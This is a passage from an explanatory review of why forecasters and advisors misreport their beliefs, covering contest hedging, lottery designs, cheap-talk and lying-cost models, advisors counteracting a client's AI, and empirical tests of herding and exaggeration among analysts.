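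*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that long contests do not remove the incentive to misreport, contrary to the common view that they do because luck averages out. Suppose one forecaster knows that each of 32 independent events has a 90% chance of happening, while her rivals know nothing and say 50% for each. If she honestly says 90%, she wins unless more than 30% of the events fail to happen. If she says 70%, her average score is lower, but she wins unless more than 40% fail. She gives up points to protect her lead, which the paper calls hedging. It also shows that no equilibrium in contests of this kind is close to honest, however many questions there are.

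The benefit to her is tiny in this example, since an honest report would lose only about eight times in 10,000. But the prize gives her no reason to be honest, and anyone who used her forecasts would be planning for a 70% chance of an event she knows is 90% likely. Forecasters who are behind have the opposite incentive and exaggerate in the hope of a lucky win.

Two forecasters can be nearly honest when they are closely matched and each is unsure how the other will do. An extra point then raises the chance of winning by about the same amount on any question, so maximizing the chance of winning is nearly the same as maximizing the score. Adding questions strengthens this effect as long as the contest stays close, but it also tends to separate the better forecaster from the worse one. With more than two good contestants, each has to beat the best of the others, which probably brings exaggeration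 back. Monroe and colleagues suggest that organizers reveal less on the leaderboard, so that contestants don't know whether they are far ahead or far behind.

### Choosing the winner by lottery

Organizers could avoid all this by paying every forecaster according to her score. They often prefer a single prize because it attracts more attention and costs less to administer. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly the best choice. Such a rule has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest report must sometimes do just as well. Their solution is to pick the winner at random, with better odds for better scores. Forecaster i wins with probability

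1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

where n is the number of forecasters and scores run from 0 to 1. The idea of subtracting the others' average comes from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*. A forecaster cannot affect what the others score, so the only way to improve her odds is to raise her own expected score, and a proper rule makes honesty the way to do that. Dividing each score by the total would also produce valid odds, but the total depends on the outcome, and forecasters would then bias their reports toward less likely outcomes.

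Under this lottery, Alice has a 39% chance of the prize if she honestly reports 0.5, and Bob and Charlie have about 31% each on average. If she claimed certainty, her chance would fall to 30%.

The drawback is that the best forecaster usually loses, because her chance of winning can never exceed 2/n in a field of n forecasters, or 2% in a field of 100. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Forecasters still do best by reporting honestly if they regard the questions as unrelated, and the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as questions are added. But Frongillo and colleagues show that the number of questions needed grows slightly faster than the number of forecasters.

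Frongillo and colleagues need far fewer questions when there are many forecasters, because they accept reports that are only nearly honest. Their contest picks each forecaster as the winner with probability proportional to exp(η × her total score), a formula borrowed from machine learning in which the organizer chooses η. When η is small, one question barely changes anyone's odds, so a forecaster's chance of winning rises almost linearly with her score on that question. She then never gains by reporting a probability more than 4η from her belief, provided η is below 0.25. The number of questions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, the slowest growth possible even if everyone were honest.

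In a contest of realistic size, the organizer still has to trade honesty against picking the right winner. The Kaggle contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no questions. Suppose the best forecaster beat every rival by an average of 0.1 points per question, which is a large margin:

| η | Largest distortion that could pay | Best forecaster's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
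| 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.4% |
| 0.025 | 0.10 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 99.5% |

The middle column is a worst-case limit, and actual distortions may be much smaller. But an organizer who insists on a guarantee of almost perfect honesty would award the prize nearly at random.

The best forecaster is harder to identify when the questions are related. A thousand questions that all depend on the same election provide little more evidence of forecasters' skill than one question does. Witkowski and colleagues show that no contest can reliably find the best forecaster in the extreme case where every question has the same answer. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) extends the nearly honest contest designs to correlated questions.

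## When does an advisor exaggerate to move someone else's decision?

An advisor may exaggerate even if it wants exactly what the decision-maker wants. Suppose the rest of the committee expects inflation of 2% and the official without a vote expects 3%. She has no special fondness for high interest rates. She only wants the committee to prepare for the inflation that is coming, which she thinks is 3%. But her colleagues give her forecast a decision weight of 0.1, so they act on

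0.1 × (her report) + 0.9 × 2%

If she honestly reports 3%, they prepare for 2.1%. To get them to prepare for 3%, she has to report 12%.

The example assumes that she has already taken into account everything her colleagues know. Suppose instead that each of ten officials has a separate, equally good source. If hers points to 3% and the other nine point to 2% on average, the best estimate is 2.1%, and the committee will reach it if she reports 3%. A report of 12% would override nine people's information with hers. So the case for exaggerating depends on the committee giving her report too little weight, and an official who overrates her own sources will tend to think that it does.

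She would also look foolish when the inflation figure came out, so a realistic advisor has to balance influence against accuracy. We can show the balance with a formula of our own, meant only as an illustration. As before, m is her belief, c is the consensus and w is her decision weight. Let b be how far the decision she wants lies from her belief. It is zero if she shares the committee's goal, and positive if she would like the committee to act as though inflation were higher than she expects. She chooses the report f that minimizes

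λ(f − m)² + (wf + (1 − w)c − m − b)²

The first term is the penalty for departing from her belief, and λ measures how much she cares about it. The second is the squared gap between the decision she gets and the decision she wants. The best report satisfies

f − m = w[b + (1 − w)(m − c)] / (λ + w²)

The square brackets contain the advisor's two reasons to exaggerate: b, her disagreement with the committee about what to do, and (1 − w)(m − c), the part of her belief that the committee would ignore if she were honest. With λ = 0.01, the well-meaning official above reports 7.5% instead of 12%, and the committee acts on 2.55%.

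Now suppose that she agrees with the consensus about inflation but wants the committee to act as if it were 0.2 points higher. With the same λ, her report depends on her weight like this:

| Decision weight (w) | Distortion of her report | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.002 |

An advisor exaggerates most when she has partial influence over the decision, specifically when her influence, w, equals the square root of λ. An official whose forecast settles the decision needs to add only 0.2 to her forecast to get what she wants. An official with almost no influence gains too little from exaggerating to justify the embarrassment.

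A decision-maker who distrusts an advisor might reasonably give its reports less weight. In this example, cutting the weight from 1 to 0.1 halves the effect on the decision but makes the report five times as distorted. This helps the committee but further misleads anyone else who takes the forecast literally.

Under the formula, an influence motive can push forecasts in either direction. If b is zero, the official exaggerates upward when she is above the consensus and downward when she is below it, just as a forecaster competing for a prize would. Even if she always wants higher rates, she will understate inflation when she expects it to be far enough below the consensus. With b = 0.2 and w = 0.1, that happens when her belief is more than 0.22 points below the consensus.

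This analysis assumes that the committee gives a colleague's forecast a fixed weight and never considers why she is forecasting 7.5%. If the committee knew that she shared its goal, it could infer that she was multiplying her difference from the consensus by 5.5, and raise her weight to 0.18 to compensate. She would then exaggerate less, multiplying by about 4.5, so the committee could raise her weight again. These adjustments end when her weight reaches 1 and she reports honestly. Well-meaning advisors therefore exaggerate because decision-makers misjudge them. The problem is harder when an advisor has a different goal, because she would not report honestly even if the committee understood her.

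### How much can a biased advisor say?

Suppose the right increase in interest rates is somewhere between 0 and 1 percentage point, with every value equally likely. The official knows the right increase but wants one 0.12 points larger. The committee wants the right increase and knows about her bias. Her advice is cheap talk, which means she loses nothing by giving a false number.

If her colleagues believed her, she would add 0.12 to the truth. If they subtracted 0.12 from her report to correct for this, she would add 0.24. So no rule for working out the exact truth from her reports can last. The reason is much the same as in the reputation model, except that here she always wants them to infer a value higher than the truth.

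In the paper that founded this literature, Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed what survives. In every equilibrium, the advisor in effect divides the range of possible truths into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth is in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it. The theorem stands.)

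With a bias of 0.12, the official can convey at most two messages, "small" and "large", divided at 0.26. If the committee hears "small", it knows only that the right increase is between 0 and 0.26, so it chooses the midpoint, 0.13. If it hears "large", it chooses 0.63. When the right increase is 0.20, the official wants 0.32, which is closer to 0.13 than to 0.63, so she truthfully says "small". When it is 0.30, she wants 0.42 and says "large". When it is exactly 0.26, she wants 0.38, which is halfway between the two choices, so she doesn't care which message she sends.

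The official will report honestly only if the intervals are unequal. If they split at 0.5, the committee would choose 0.25 or 0.75, and an official who knew that the right increase was 0.45 would say "large" because 0.75 is closer to the 0.57 she wanted. The "large" interval has to start low enough that she no longer gains by saying "large" when the right increase is below it. In this example, each interval must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias.

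A smaller bias allows more messages. According to Hasani Balyani and colleagues, who use this example to test language models, the maximum is seven messages for a bias of 0.01, four for 0.04 and three for 0.08. Once the bias reaches 0.25, she can convey nothing. Even with a smaller bias she may convey nothing, because there is always an equilibrium in which the committee ignores her.

Both sides lose from this. The committee's expected squared error is 0.083 with no advice, 0.035 with two messages, and zero if the official is honest. Her own expected loss, measured as the squared gap between the decision and the one she wants, is 0.050 with two messages. It would be 0.014 if she could commit to telling the truth, but without that commitment the committee has no reason to believe a precise statement from her.

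The committee would even do better to let her set the rate. She would always set it 0.12 too high, for a squared error of 0.014, less than half the error it gets when it listens to her and decides for itself.

### When false claims are costly

Cheap talk explains why biased advice is vague, but it does not really explain exaggeration. If nothing ties words to their usual meanings, the official could say "small" for large increases, as long as her colleagues understood. Real advisors make specific claims and have reasons to avoid false ones. An auditor may catch them, falsifying the numbers may take work, or they may dislike lying.

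*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds such a cost to Crawford and Sobel's model. In the version that matches our example, the official loses k times the squared difference between what she claims and what she knows, in addition to her loss from an unwanted decision. In the equilibrium that Kartik studies, she inflates her claim and bears the lying cost, but the committee knows how much she inflates and can recover the truth.

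The advisor still exaggerates because an honest claim would now mislead the committee. Suppose k = 1 and the right increase is 0.30. She claims 0.42, and the committee correctly concludes that 0.30 is right. If she claimed 0.30, the committee would adjust that down too and choose 0.19.

Inflation has to stop at the top of the scale. When k = 1, an official who knows that the right increase is anything above 0.83 claims the maximum of 1, and the committee can only choose the middle of that range. The lower the cost of lying, the more often she ends up at the maximum:

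| Cost of lying (k) | Her claim when 0.30 is right | Committee's choice | Truths the committee can recover exactly | Committee's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cheap talk) | "large" | 0.63 | none | 0.035 |
| 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.30 | up to 0.56 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.30 | up to 0.83 | 0.0004 |

Even a modest penalty for lying makes her advice far more useful and reverses the argument for letting her decide. Kartik finds that in this example, when k is at least 0.25, the committee does better to keep the decision and listen to her, however biased she is.

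At k = 0.25, the official more than doubles the true figure and the committee still makes exactly the right choice, so her claim misleads only listeners who don't know how she inflates her figures. Yet Kartik also shows that having some gullible listeners can act like a cost of lying. If the committee might take her literally, she won't claim 0.9 when she wants 0.42, because it might raise rates by 0.9. But the claim that works best on a gullible committee is the decision she wants, which is already 0.12 too high, so this doesn't pull her toward the truth.

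People in laboratory versions of the cheap-talk game behave as if they disliked lying. Vespa and Wilson (2015), in *Communication with Multiple Senders*, summarize earlier experiments with one advisor. The advice becomes less informative as the advisor's bias grows, as Crawford and Sobel predict, but advisors are more truthful and listeners more trusting than they would be in equilibrium. Language models playing the advisor also reveal too much, according to Hasani Balyani and colleagues. Crawford and Sobel's intervals therefore probably understate how much a biased advisor will convey. They are more useful as a warning about what happens if advisors come to care only about the decision.

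### Tug-of-war among advisors

Most committees hear from several advisors, and each advisor has to consider what the others might report. *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games* (Rausser, Simon and Zhao, 2015) studies what happens when a fixed procedure averages everyone's reports and nobody tries to infer from them what the advisors actually know.

One of their examples is a corporate board deciding how much to invest in a project. Suppose three members each investigate one aspect, such as revenue, cost or risk, and learn its true score from 0 to 10. The board averages the reported scores and invests accordingly. Everyone agrees that the investment should depend on the average true score, but the enthusiast wants the board to act as if that average were 0.25 points higher, the skeptic wants it to act as if it were 0.25 lower, and the third member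 is neutral. All three know each other's preferences.

If the others are honest, the enthusiast adds 0.75 to her score, because her report makes up only a third of the average. This is our formula with w = 1/3 and no concern for accuracy. But the skeptic anticipates this, so he subtracts 0.75 to get the decision he wants and another 0.75 to cancel what she added. She then needs to add 2.25, and he needs to subtract 3. Rausser and colleagues call the amount used to cancel another member's exaggeration counter-exaggeration. They prove that without limits on what members may report, no equilibrium exists in which each member follows a definite rule.

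A scale from 0 to 10 stops the escalation, because neither the enthusiast nor the skeptic can report a score outside it. If all true scores are equally likely, in equilibrium the enthusiast adds 3.9 points and the skeptic subtracts 3.9. The enthusiast therefore reports a 10 whenever the true score is above 6.1. Only 0.75 of her 3.9 points raise the average by the amount she wants, and the other 3.1 offset the skeptic.

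Rausser and colleagues prove that every member except at most one will sometimes hit a limit, and that the exaggeration grows with the size of the group. For a member with the same modest bias on a board where opposing biases balance:

| Board members | Points the member adds | How often the member reports a 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9 | 39% |
| 5 | 5.0 | 50% |
| 9 | 6.7 | 67% |

The board's decisions are much more accurate than its members' reports. On a balanced board, the opposing distortions cancel on average. The board loses information only when a member reports a 0 or a 10, because it can't tell how far past the limit she wanted to go. With three members, the average of the reports has a root-mean-square error of about 0.55 points, compared with about 1.67 if the board had no reports and always assumed a score of 5. Adding biased members also helps if they investigate aspects nobody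 else would have, because even a distorted report carries some information.

Widening the scale changes the reports but not the decisions. If the board allowed scores from −10 to 20, the enthusiast would add 13.9 points instead of 3.9, the skeptic would subtract as much, and the investment would be the same. But a scale with a limit at only one end favors one side. When reports cannot go below zero but have no upper limit, as with prices or cost estimates, the member who most wants a high number gets exactly the decision she wants on average. The other members try to pull the average down, but they cannot report less than zero.

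These results depend on a decision-maker that averages mechanically. Rausser and colleagues point out that many institutions do this, though it may sound unrealistic for a board of directors. Their best-known example is LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate calculated by averaging banks' estimates of their own borrowing costs after discarding the extremes. The banks had a financial interest in the result, and charges of manipulation led to very large settlements.

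### Why large consultations sound extreme

Members of a group can exaggerate even if none of them has a known bias. Kawamura (2008), in *Communication for Public Goods*, considers a local authority that asks residents how much to spend on a public service. Each resident has a favorite level between 0 and 1, with all levels equally likely. The authority wants to choose the level that is best for the residents as a whole, which is the average of their favorites.

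A single resident has no reason to lie. But if there are ten, a resident who wants 0.6 and honestly says so can expect the authority to choose 0.51, because the other nine will average about 0.5. She would have to report 1.5 to get 0.6, so she reports the highest number she can. A resident who wants 0.4 has the same reason to report the lowest. Kawamura proves that full honesty is impossible in equilibrium with two or more residents.

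Each resident exaggerates only because her own input has so little influence on the decision. She is not trying to counteract her neighbors, since she does not know which way they lean and expects their exaggerations to cancel each other out.

Kawamura analyzes how exaggeration affects a survey that asks residents whether spending should be high, with five possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The authority knows that residents exaggerate and interprets their answers accordingly.

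| Residents consulted | Share who give one of the two strongest answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 10 | 97% |

With ten residents, those who "strongly agree" want a level of about 0.76 on average. An authority that took the answers at face value would assume that these residents wanted levels in the top fifth of the range and estimate their average at 0.9. The middle answers become very precise, but almost nobody gives them. Residents can answer a yes-or-no question honestly however many of them there are, because it leaves no room to overstate how strongly they feel.

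The lost detail matters less if the authority already knows how opinion is spread across the population, because it can then easily guess a large group's average without asking anybody. The loss is more serious if the authority is consulting people to find out whether opinion has shifted.

Kawamura also considers experts who have a known bias and little influence on the decision. Suppose six experts advise on emissions policy, and one of them wants a policy 0.15 stricter than his evidence supports. He will still understate his findings if they point to a level below 0.32, because he expects the other five to make the policy stricter than he wants. Our formula gives the same threshold. An expert whose sponsor favors strict rules can therefore exaggerate the case for lax ones.

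### Can a decision-maker play experts off against each other?

In theory, a decision-maker can sometimes learn everything two biased experts know, if their biases concern different issues. Suppose a minister must choose a program's size and starting date. One expert agrees with her about the size but wants a later start, and the other agrees about the start but wants a bigger program. If she follows each expert only on the issue where that expert agrees with her, neither gains by lying. Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that a similar method works much more generally, though the minister may have to compare the experts' advice across both issues.

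Vespa and Wilson tested this in a laboratory experiment with 129,600 possible answers. Most experts exaggerated in the direction they preferred, however their biases were arranged. When each expert shared the decision-maker's goal on one issue, just under a quarter of decisions were exactly right and many more were close.

Decision-makers did worse when both experts were biased on both issues, although the experts' reports still contained enough information to find the answer. If the experts leaned in opposite directions on an issue, decision-makers averaged the two reports, giving more weight to the less biased expert. If both experts leaned the same way, decision-makers often took the less extreme report and lowered it by a fixed amount. These methods are sensible for a single issue, but decision-makers treated each issue separately and ignored what an expert's exaggeration on one revealed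 about the other. The experiment suggests that people discount biased advice, but not in a way that fully recovers the truth.

### Advising a client who also asks an AI

Competing advice may now come from the client's own AI system. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a professional advisor whose client may check the advice with an assistant such as ChatGPT. The advisor can often predict the AI's answer by asking it the same question, but does not know whether the client will ask.

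Suppose a client expects inflation of 2% and her advisor wants her to plan for 3%. She gives his estimate the same weight as her own, so he has to say 4% if she consults nobody else. She could also ask her AI, which would answer 2%, and she would give that answer as much weight as the other two estimates combined. If the advisor were sure that she would ask it, he would have to say 6% to bring her to 3%.

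If there is an even chance that she will ask the AI, his best recommendation is 4.4%. She then plans for 3.2% if she doesn't ask and 2.6% if she does, so he misses his target either way. His recommendation stays closer to 4% than to 6% because it affects her plan less when she also has the AI's advice, so he tailors it mainly to the case in which she listens to him alone.

The more likely the client is to consult the AI, the more the advisor exaggerates to counteract it. He exaggerates most for this purpose when she trusts the AI moderately, so partial influence again produces the greatest distortion. In the example, 0.4 points of his exaggeration are meant to offset the AI. That falls to about 0.09 if she trusts the AI a tenth as much, because there is little to offset, and to about 0.16 if she trusts it ten times as much, because he can offset very little of its effect. Liu and Sinchaisri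 also consider an advisor who finds it costly to depart from some reference recommendation, and their solution has the same structure as our formula.

An advisor may exaggerate even when he wants the client to reach the correct answer. If a conscientious professional knows that the client's AI is wrong, he has the same reason to overstate his case as someone trying to sell something, because he also needs to counteract the AI's answer. If the AI gives the answer he wants the client to reach, he doesn't need to counteract it, but he will still exaggerate to overcome the client's own mistaken estimate.

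The client in this model treats the advisor's recommendation as an honest estimate, however extreme it is. That may be realistic for a single meeting. But if advisors routinely said 4.4% when they meant 3%, experienced clients would presumably discount their advice, and a frank advisor who said 3% would have even less effect.

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting experiment in which 69 people played a city manager and received prewritten recommendations labeled as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI or a human expert. When participants saw both AI recommendations, they gave about a third of the weight to their own first guess and split the rest between the two. In some rounds, the researchers deliberately skewed the city system's recommendation in the opposite direction from the personal AI's error. This reduced the average error of participants' final forecasts compared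 with unadjusted advice, but did not eliminate it, partly because the adjustment ignored the weight people gave their first guess. The experiment shows that counteracting a client's AI can work, but not how often real advisors do it, because the researchers chose the adjustment themselves.

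## Do financial analysts and economic forecasters conform or exaggerate?

Analysts can make nearly the same earnings forecast without copying one another, because they read the same accounts and hear the same announcements. If a company reveals that it has lost its biggest customer, twenty analysts may all cut their forecasts that afternoon, each reporting what they honestly believe.

Forecasts that cluster tightly and turn out badly wrong are weak evidence of conformity. Suppose forecasters' private signals are a tenth as precise as the public information. Honest forecasters give their signals a weight of only 1/11. In any one year, their forecasts have a standard deviation of about 0.3 around the average, but their typical error is about 0.95. Marinovic and colleagues raise this objection to a 2005 paper by Guedj and Bouchaud, who took such a pattern as a strong sign of herding.

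### A test that uses the outcome

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who Herds?*, proposed a test that avoids this problem. If an analyst honestly reports her median estimate, actual earnings are as likely to come in above her forecast as below it. This should hold whether her forecast is above or below the published consensus, because her estimate already takes that consensus into account. If she exaggerates, her forecasts above the consensus will be too high more than half the time, and those below it will be too low more than half the time. If she conforms, each of these errors will happen less than half the time.

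The test statistic, S, is the average of these two shares. Suppose an analyst makes 100 forecasts above the consensus, of which 60 prove too high, and 100 below it, of which 58 prove too low. Her S is 0.59, which points to exaggeration.

Averaging the two shares keeps bad luck from distorting the result. If an unexpected recession had cut everyone's earnings, perhaps 75 of her high forecasts would have been too high, but only 43 of her low forecasts too low. S would still be 0.59. Constant optimism largely cancels out for the same reason, so an analyst who is much too optimistic about every company can still score 0.5.

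In the running example, where private and public information are equally precise, the behaviors from earlier sections would produce these values over a long record:

| Weight on the private signal | Behavior | S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | conforms to protect a reputation | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | reports honestly | 0.50 |
| 0.62 | exaggerates to win a contest | 0.57 |
| 1.00 | passes on the raw signal | 0.75 |

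Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts' earnings forecasts overshot the consensus in the direction of the analysts' private information, and found no support for conformity. The researchers call the overshoot economically large. It was smaller when analysts had more information, as the contest model predicts.

Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues (2009), in *Do German security analysts herd?*, applied the test to earnings forecasts by German analysts and found that they exaggerate too. Chen and Jiang (2006) checked whether analysts' errors were related to how far their forecasts departed from the consensus and, according to Marinovic and colleagues, also found that analysts give their private information too much weight.

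### How large is the exaggeration?

S measures how often forecasts overshoot, but not by how much. In a 2001 Stanford paper, *Measuring Herding and Exaggeration by Equity Analysts and Other Opinion Sellers*, Eric Zitzewitz estimated that analysts exaggerate their differences from the consensus by an average factor of about 2.4. If the consensus is $1.00 a share, an analyst who expects $1.10 would typically publish $1.24.

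A factor of 2.4 doesn't require a very high S. If analysts' private signals were a twentieth as precise as the public information, S would be only about 0.60, because the exaggeration would still be small compared with the uncertainty about earnings.

Dividing every analyst's difference from the consensus by 2.4 would be a crude way for an investor to undo the exaggeration. Zitzewitz found that the future forecasts of the top tenth of analysts contained roughly six times as much new information as those of the bottom 40%.

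Marinovic and colleagues fitted their model of contests and reputation to the forecasts of American economic growth that *Business Week* published at the end of each year from 1972 to 2004. They estimated that forecasters gave their private information a weight of 0.27, when an honest forecaster would have given it 0.13. If a forecaster's private information indicated growth three percentage points above the public estimate, her honest forecast would be about 0.4 points above that estimate, but she would publish one about 0.8 points above it. We calculate that such forecasters would have an S of about 0.62.

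Their finding that competition mattered far more than reputation rests on an estimate of 0.005 for δ, reputation's share of the payoff. The size of δ depends on the units in which growth is measured, so a small value can still have a large effect. With their other estimates, a δ of only 0.013 would make the forecasts honest, and 0.018 would make them uninformative. Forecasters who cared only about the contest would have put a weight of 0.32 on their signals. By this calculation, concern for reputation removes more than a quarter of the exaggeration, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

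The *Business Week* estimate has other weaknesses. It uses 1,318 forecasts but only 33 outcomes, and it treats the years as independent. It also uses the spread of forecasts to estimate how noisy forecasters' signals are. If part of that spread comes from forecasters using different models of the economy, the method will overstate the noise and set the honest weight too low.

### Evidence that analysts conform

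Analysts also recommend whether to buy or sell a stock, and the evidence suggests that they conform when they do. *Do Analysts Herd?* (Jegadeesh and Kim, 2007) examined how stock prices respond when analysts change their recommendations. If investors know that analysts prefer to stay near the consensus, they should assume that an analyst who moves away from it has a strong reason. Prices did react more to changes away from the consensus than to changes toward it. According to *Analysts might herd but don't trample investors* (Emory Business, 2011), the researchers think investors anticipate the herding and respond appropriately, so it need not destabilize prices.

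This evidence is less direct than a comparison of forecasts with outcomes. A recommendation that moves toward the consensus may affect prices less simply because it repeats what other analysts have already published. The finding is also compatible with the results on earnings, because the same analyst could exaggerate her earnings forecast, which journalists and clients can rank for accuracy, while keeping her recommendation close to the consensus.

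*Do financial analysts herd?*, a study of earnings forecasts, is harder to reconcile with the contest model. It uses brokerage mergers as a natural experiment to test how the number of analysts covering a company affects the spread of their forecasts. In the theory behind the test, more forecasters should narrow the spread if analysts want to stay close to one another and widen it if they want to stand apart. The study finds strong evidence that analysts have an incentive to conform.

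This finding and a high S could both be right, because S compares forecasts with honest ones, while the merger test measures how analysts respond to having more or fewer rivals. Analysts who overrate their own information but dislike standing alone could exaggerate overall and still bunch together when more rivals cover the same company.

Marinovic and colleagues cite Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) and Clement and Tse (2005) as finding that less experienced analysts herd more. They consider this consistent with the reputation motive, because young analysts still have to establish a reputation. But young analysts may also have weaker sources, and an honest analyst with a weak source should stay close to the consensus.

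Clement and Tse found that financial analysts' bold forecasts were more accurate than those close to the consensus. This could mean either that cautious analysts were withholding useful information or that bold analysts had more of it. Lamont (2002) found that older and more established economic forecasters made more extreme and less accurate forecasts, which looks more like exaggeration than superior knowledge.

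It is also unclear whether forecasters herd more when the future is especially uncertain. In the same review, Marinovic and colleagues cite Olsen (1996), who linked uncertainty to more herding, and Evgeniou and colleagues (2010), who showed that low-skilled analysts become bolder as uncertainty rises.

A forecaster may also conform most of the time and occasionally make a bold forecast. Félix, Kräussl and Stork, in *Strategic bias and popularity effect in the prediction of economic surprises*, argue that paying forecasters for both accuracy and publicity encourages this. Forecasters stay near the median unless they think they know something others don't. A few bold forecasts then skew the distribution, and the researchers find that this skew predicts surprises in a wide range of American economic figures, so dismissing the outliers as attention-seeking would discard useful information.

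### When optimism pays

Analysts can also bias their forecasts consistently in one direction, usually upward. Their employers may want investment-banking business from the companies they cover, or commissions from customers who buy the stock. Analysts may also need company managers to keep talking to them. Marinovic and colleagues cite research supporting each explanation.

Hong and Kubik (2003) found that analysts with a history of optimism had more successful careers than equally accurate analysts without one. This is evidence about the reward itself, whereas most researchers observe only the forecasts and have to guess at the reward. It doesn't show that analysts lied to get ahead, since employers may have promoted people who were sincerely optimistic, but clients would get overly optimistic advice in either case.

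Competition seems to restrain this bias. Hong and Kacperczyk (2010) studied mergers between brokerage houses, which reduce the number of analysts covering a company, and found that forecasts were more biased when there was less competition. In the contest models, however, competition makes forecasters exaggerate. An employer or client who adds analysts might therefore reduce their shared optimism while giving each of them more reason to stand out.

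The S test would miss most of this optimism. If every honest forecast in the running example were raised by 0.3, about 66% of the forecasts above the consensus would be too high, but only 34% of those below it would be too low, and S would be exactly 0.5. Dishonest forecasts can therefore score well on the test.

### Currency forecasts and the problem of noise

Some of the most extensive recent evidence comes from currency markets. *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, a European Central Bank working paper by Allayioti and Garratt, studied forecasts of nine currencies against the dollar from 1995 to 2024. Most of the forecasters worked for investment banks, and others worked for consultancies and research institutes.

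About 77% of forecasters had an S of at least 0.5, compared with the roughly 50% one would expect if they were all honest. This count includes people whose scores were barely above 0.5, and some forecasters had made as few as ten forecasts. A related test asks whether a forecaster's errors depend on how far her forecast was from the consensus. Averaged across currencies and horizons of one, three and six months, the paper's detailed results show statistically significant exaggeration for about half of forecasters and significant conformity for about 2%. (The paper's own summary gives 31% and 18%, which doesn't match those results.)

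A third test appears to show conformity instead. It measures whether forecasters above the consensus later revised their forecasts down and those below it revised theirs up. About 89% of the individual results indicated conformity, but the share fell to about 46% when Allayioti and Garratt assumed, more realistically, that forecasters could see only an older consensus.

Much of the remaining conformity may be an illusion. *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?* (Clements, 2017) showed that typical tests can falsely indicate herding when forecasters disagree for other reasons. Suppose a spreadsheet error puts a bank's March forecast 2% above the consensus. When the bank corrects the error in April, its forecast moves toward the consensus, even though nobody at the bank has looked at other forecasts.

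The same mistake can look like exaggeration in the S test. In March the bank's forecast was above the consensus for no good reason, so it was likely to prove too high. In the running example, if honest forecasters make random errors half as large as the usual spread of their forecasts, their S rises from 0.50 to 0.56, almost the same as the 0.57 for forecasters who exaggerate to win a contest. Random errors can therefore make honest forecasters appear to conform in a test of revisions and to exaggerate in a test of outcomes.

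Currency forecasts are very noisy. At horizons of up to six months, more than nine in ten forecasters would have had smaller typical errors if they had always predicted no change. Forecasters with so little useful private information should have stayed close to the current rate. They may have made bold forecasts to attract clients, or because they sincerely trusted models that didn't work.

Many forecasters also stayed on the same side of the consensus for years. In year-ahead forecasts, 33% to 43% of forecasters, depending on the currency, were on average significantly above or below the consensus. Year-ahead forecasts overlap, so the test may overstate how persistent these differences were. But an unusual model of the economy could explain a persistent difference better than a desire only to win a contest, which would give a forecaster no reason to favor one side. Allayioti and Garratt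 conclude that the disagreement mostly reflects different views, noise and individual error, with some signs of deliberate exaggeration. Adding measures of economic and political uncertainty made little difference to their results.

### Strategy or overconfidence?

Overconfident forecasters put too much weight on their own information, just as contestants do. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that overconfidence cannot explain their results for earnings analysts, because the bias varied with how many analysts covered a company and followed a particular pattern when analysts revised their forecasts. Economists studying broader surveys still disagree about the explanation.

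In *Biased Surveys*, Gemmi and Valchev (2023) use the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly American survey with about 40 participants, to argue that forecasters report strategically. A forecaster who wants to stand out should give too much weight to what she alone knows and too little to what everybody knows. Gemmi and Valchev therefore tried to predict each forecaster's errors from her latest revision and from the gap between last quarter's consensus and her own previous forecast. An honest forecaster's errors shouldn't be predictable from either.

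Forecasters' errors were predictable from both their revisions and the gap between the previous consensus and their own previous forecasts. For most of the 15 economic variables, forecasters revised too much in response to new information overall, but for all 15 they gave too little weight to the previous consensus. Suppose the last consensus for economic growth was one point above a forecaster's own previous forecast. For any given revision she then made, growth typically came in 0.57 points higher, relative to her new forecast, than if there had been no gap. Forecasters also neglected the consensus more than they neglected newly published data, as one would expect if they were trying to differ from their rivals.

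Although the survey is anonymous, it can still include forecasts designed to impress clients, because participants may submit forecasts they have already made. Gemmi and Valchev cite a European Central Bank questionnaire in which more than 80% of participants in a similar survey said they submitted their latest existing forecast instead of preparing a new one.

They then ran the same tests on forecasts by Federal Reserve staff, who prepare them for internal use and don't release them for five years. The staff mostly showed neither bias, except on two measures of government spending and, for the neglect of the consensus, consumer prices. The version published in the *Journal of Monetary Economics*, *Biased surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2026), also reports that these biases are absent where forecasters lack the strategic incentive.

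The comparison is suggestive, but the two groups differ in more than their incentives. Federal Reserve economists produce one forecast together, so their individual mistakes and enthusiasms may partly cancel out. Having only one staff forecast each time also makes the estimates less precise. For economic growth, the staff's estimated neglect of the consensus is 0.22, with a margin of error that extends above 0.5.

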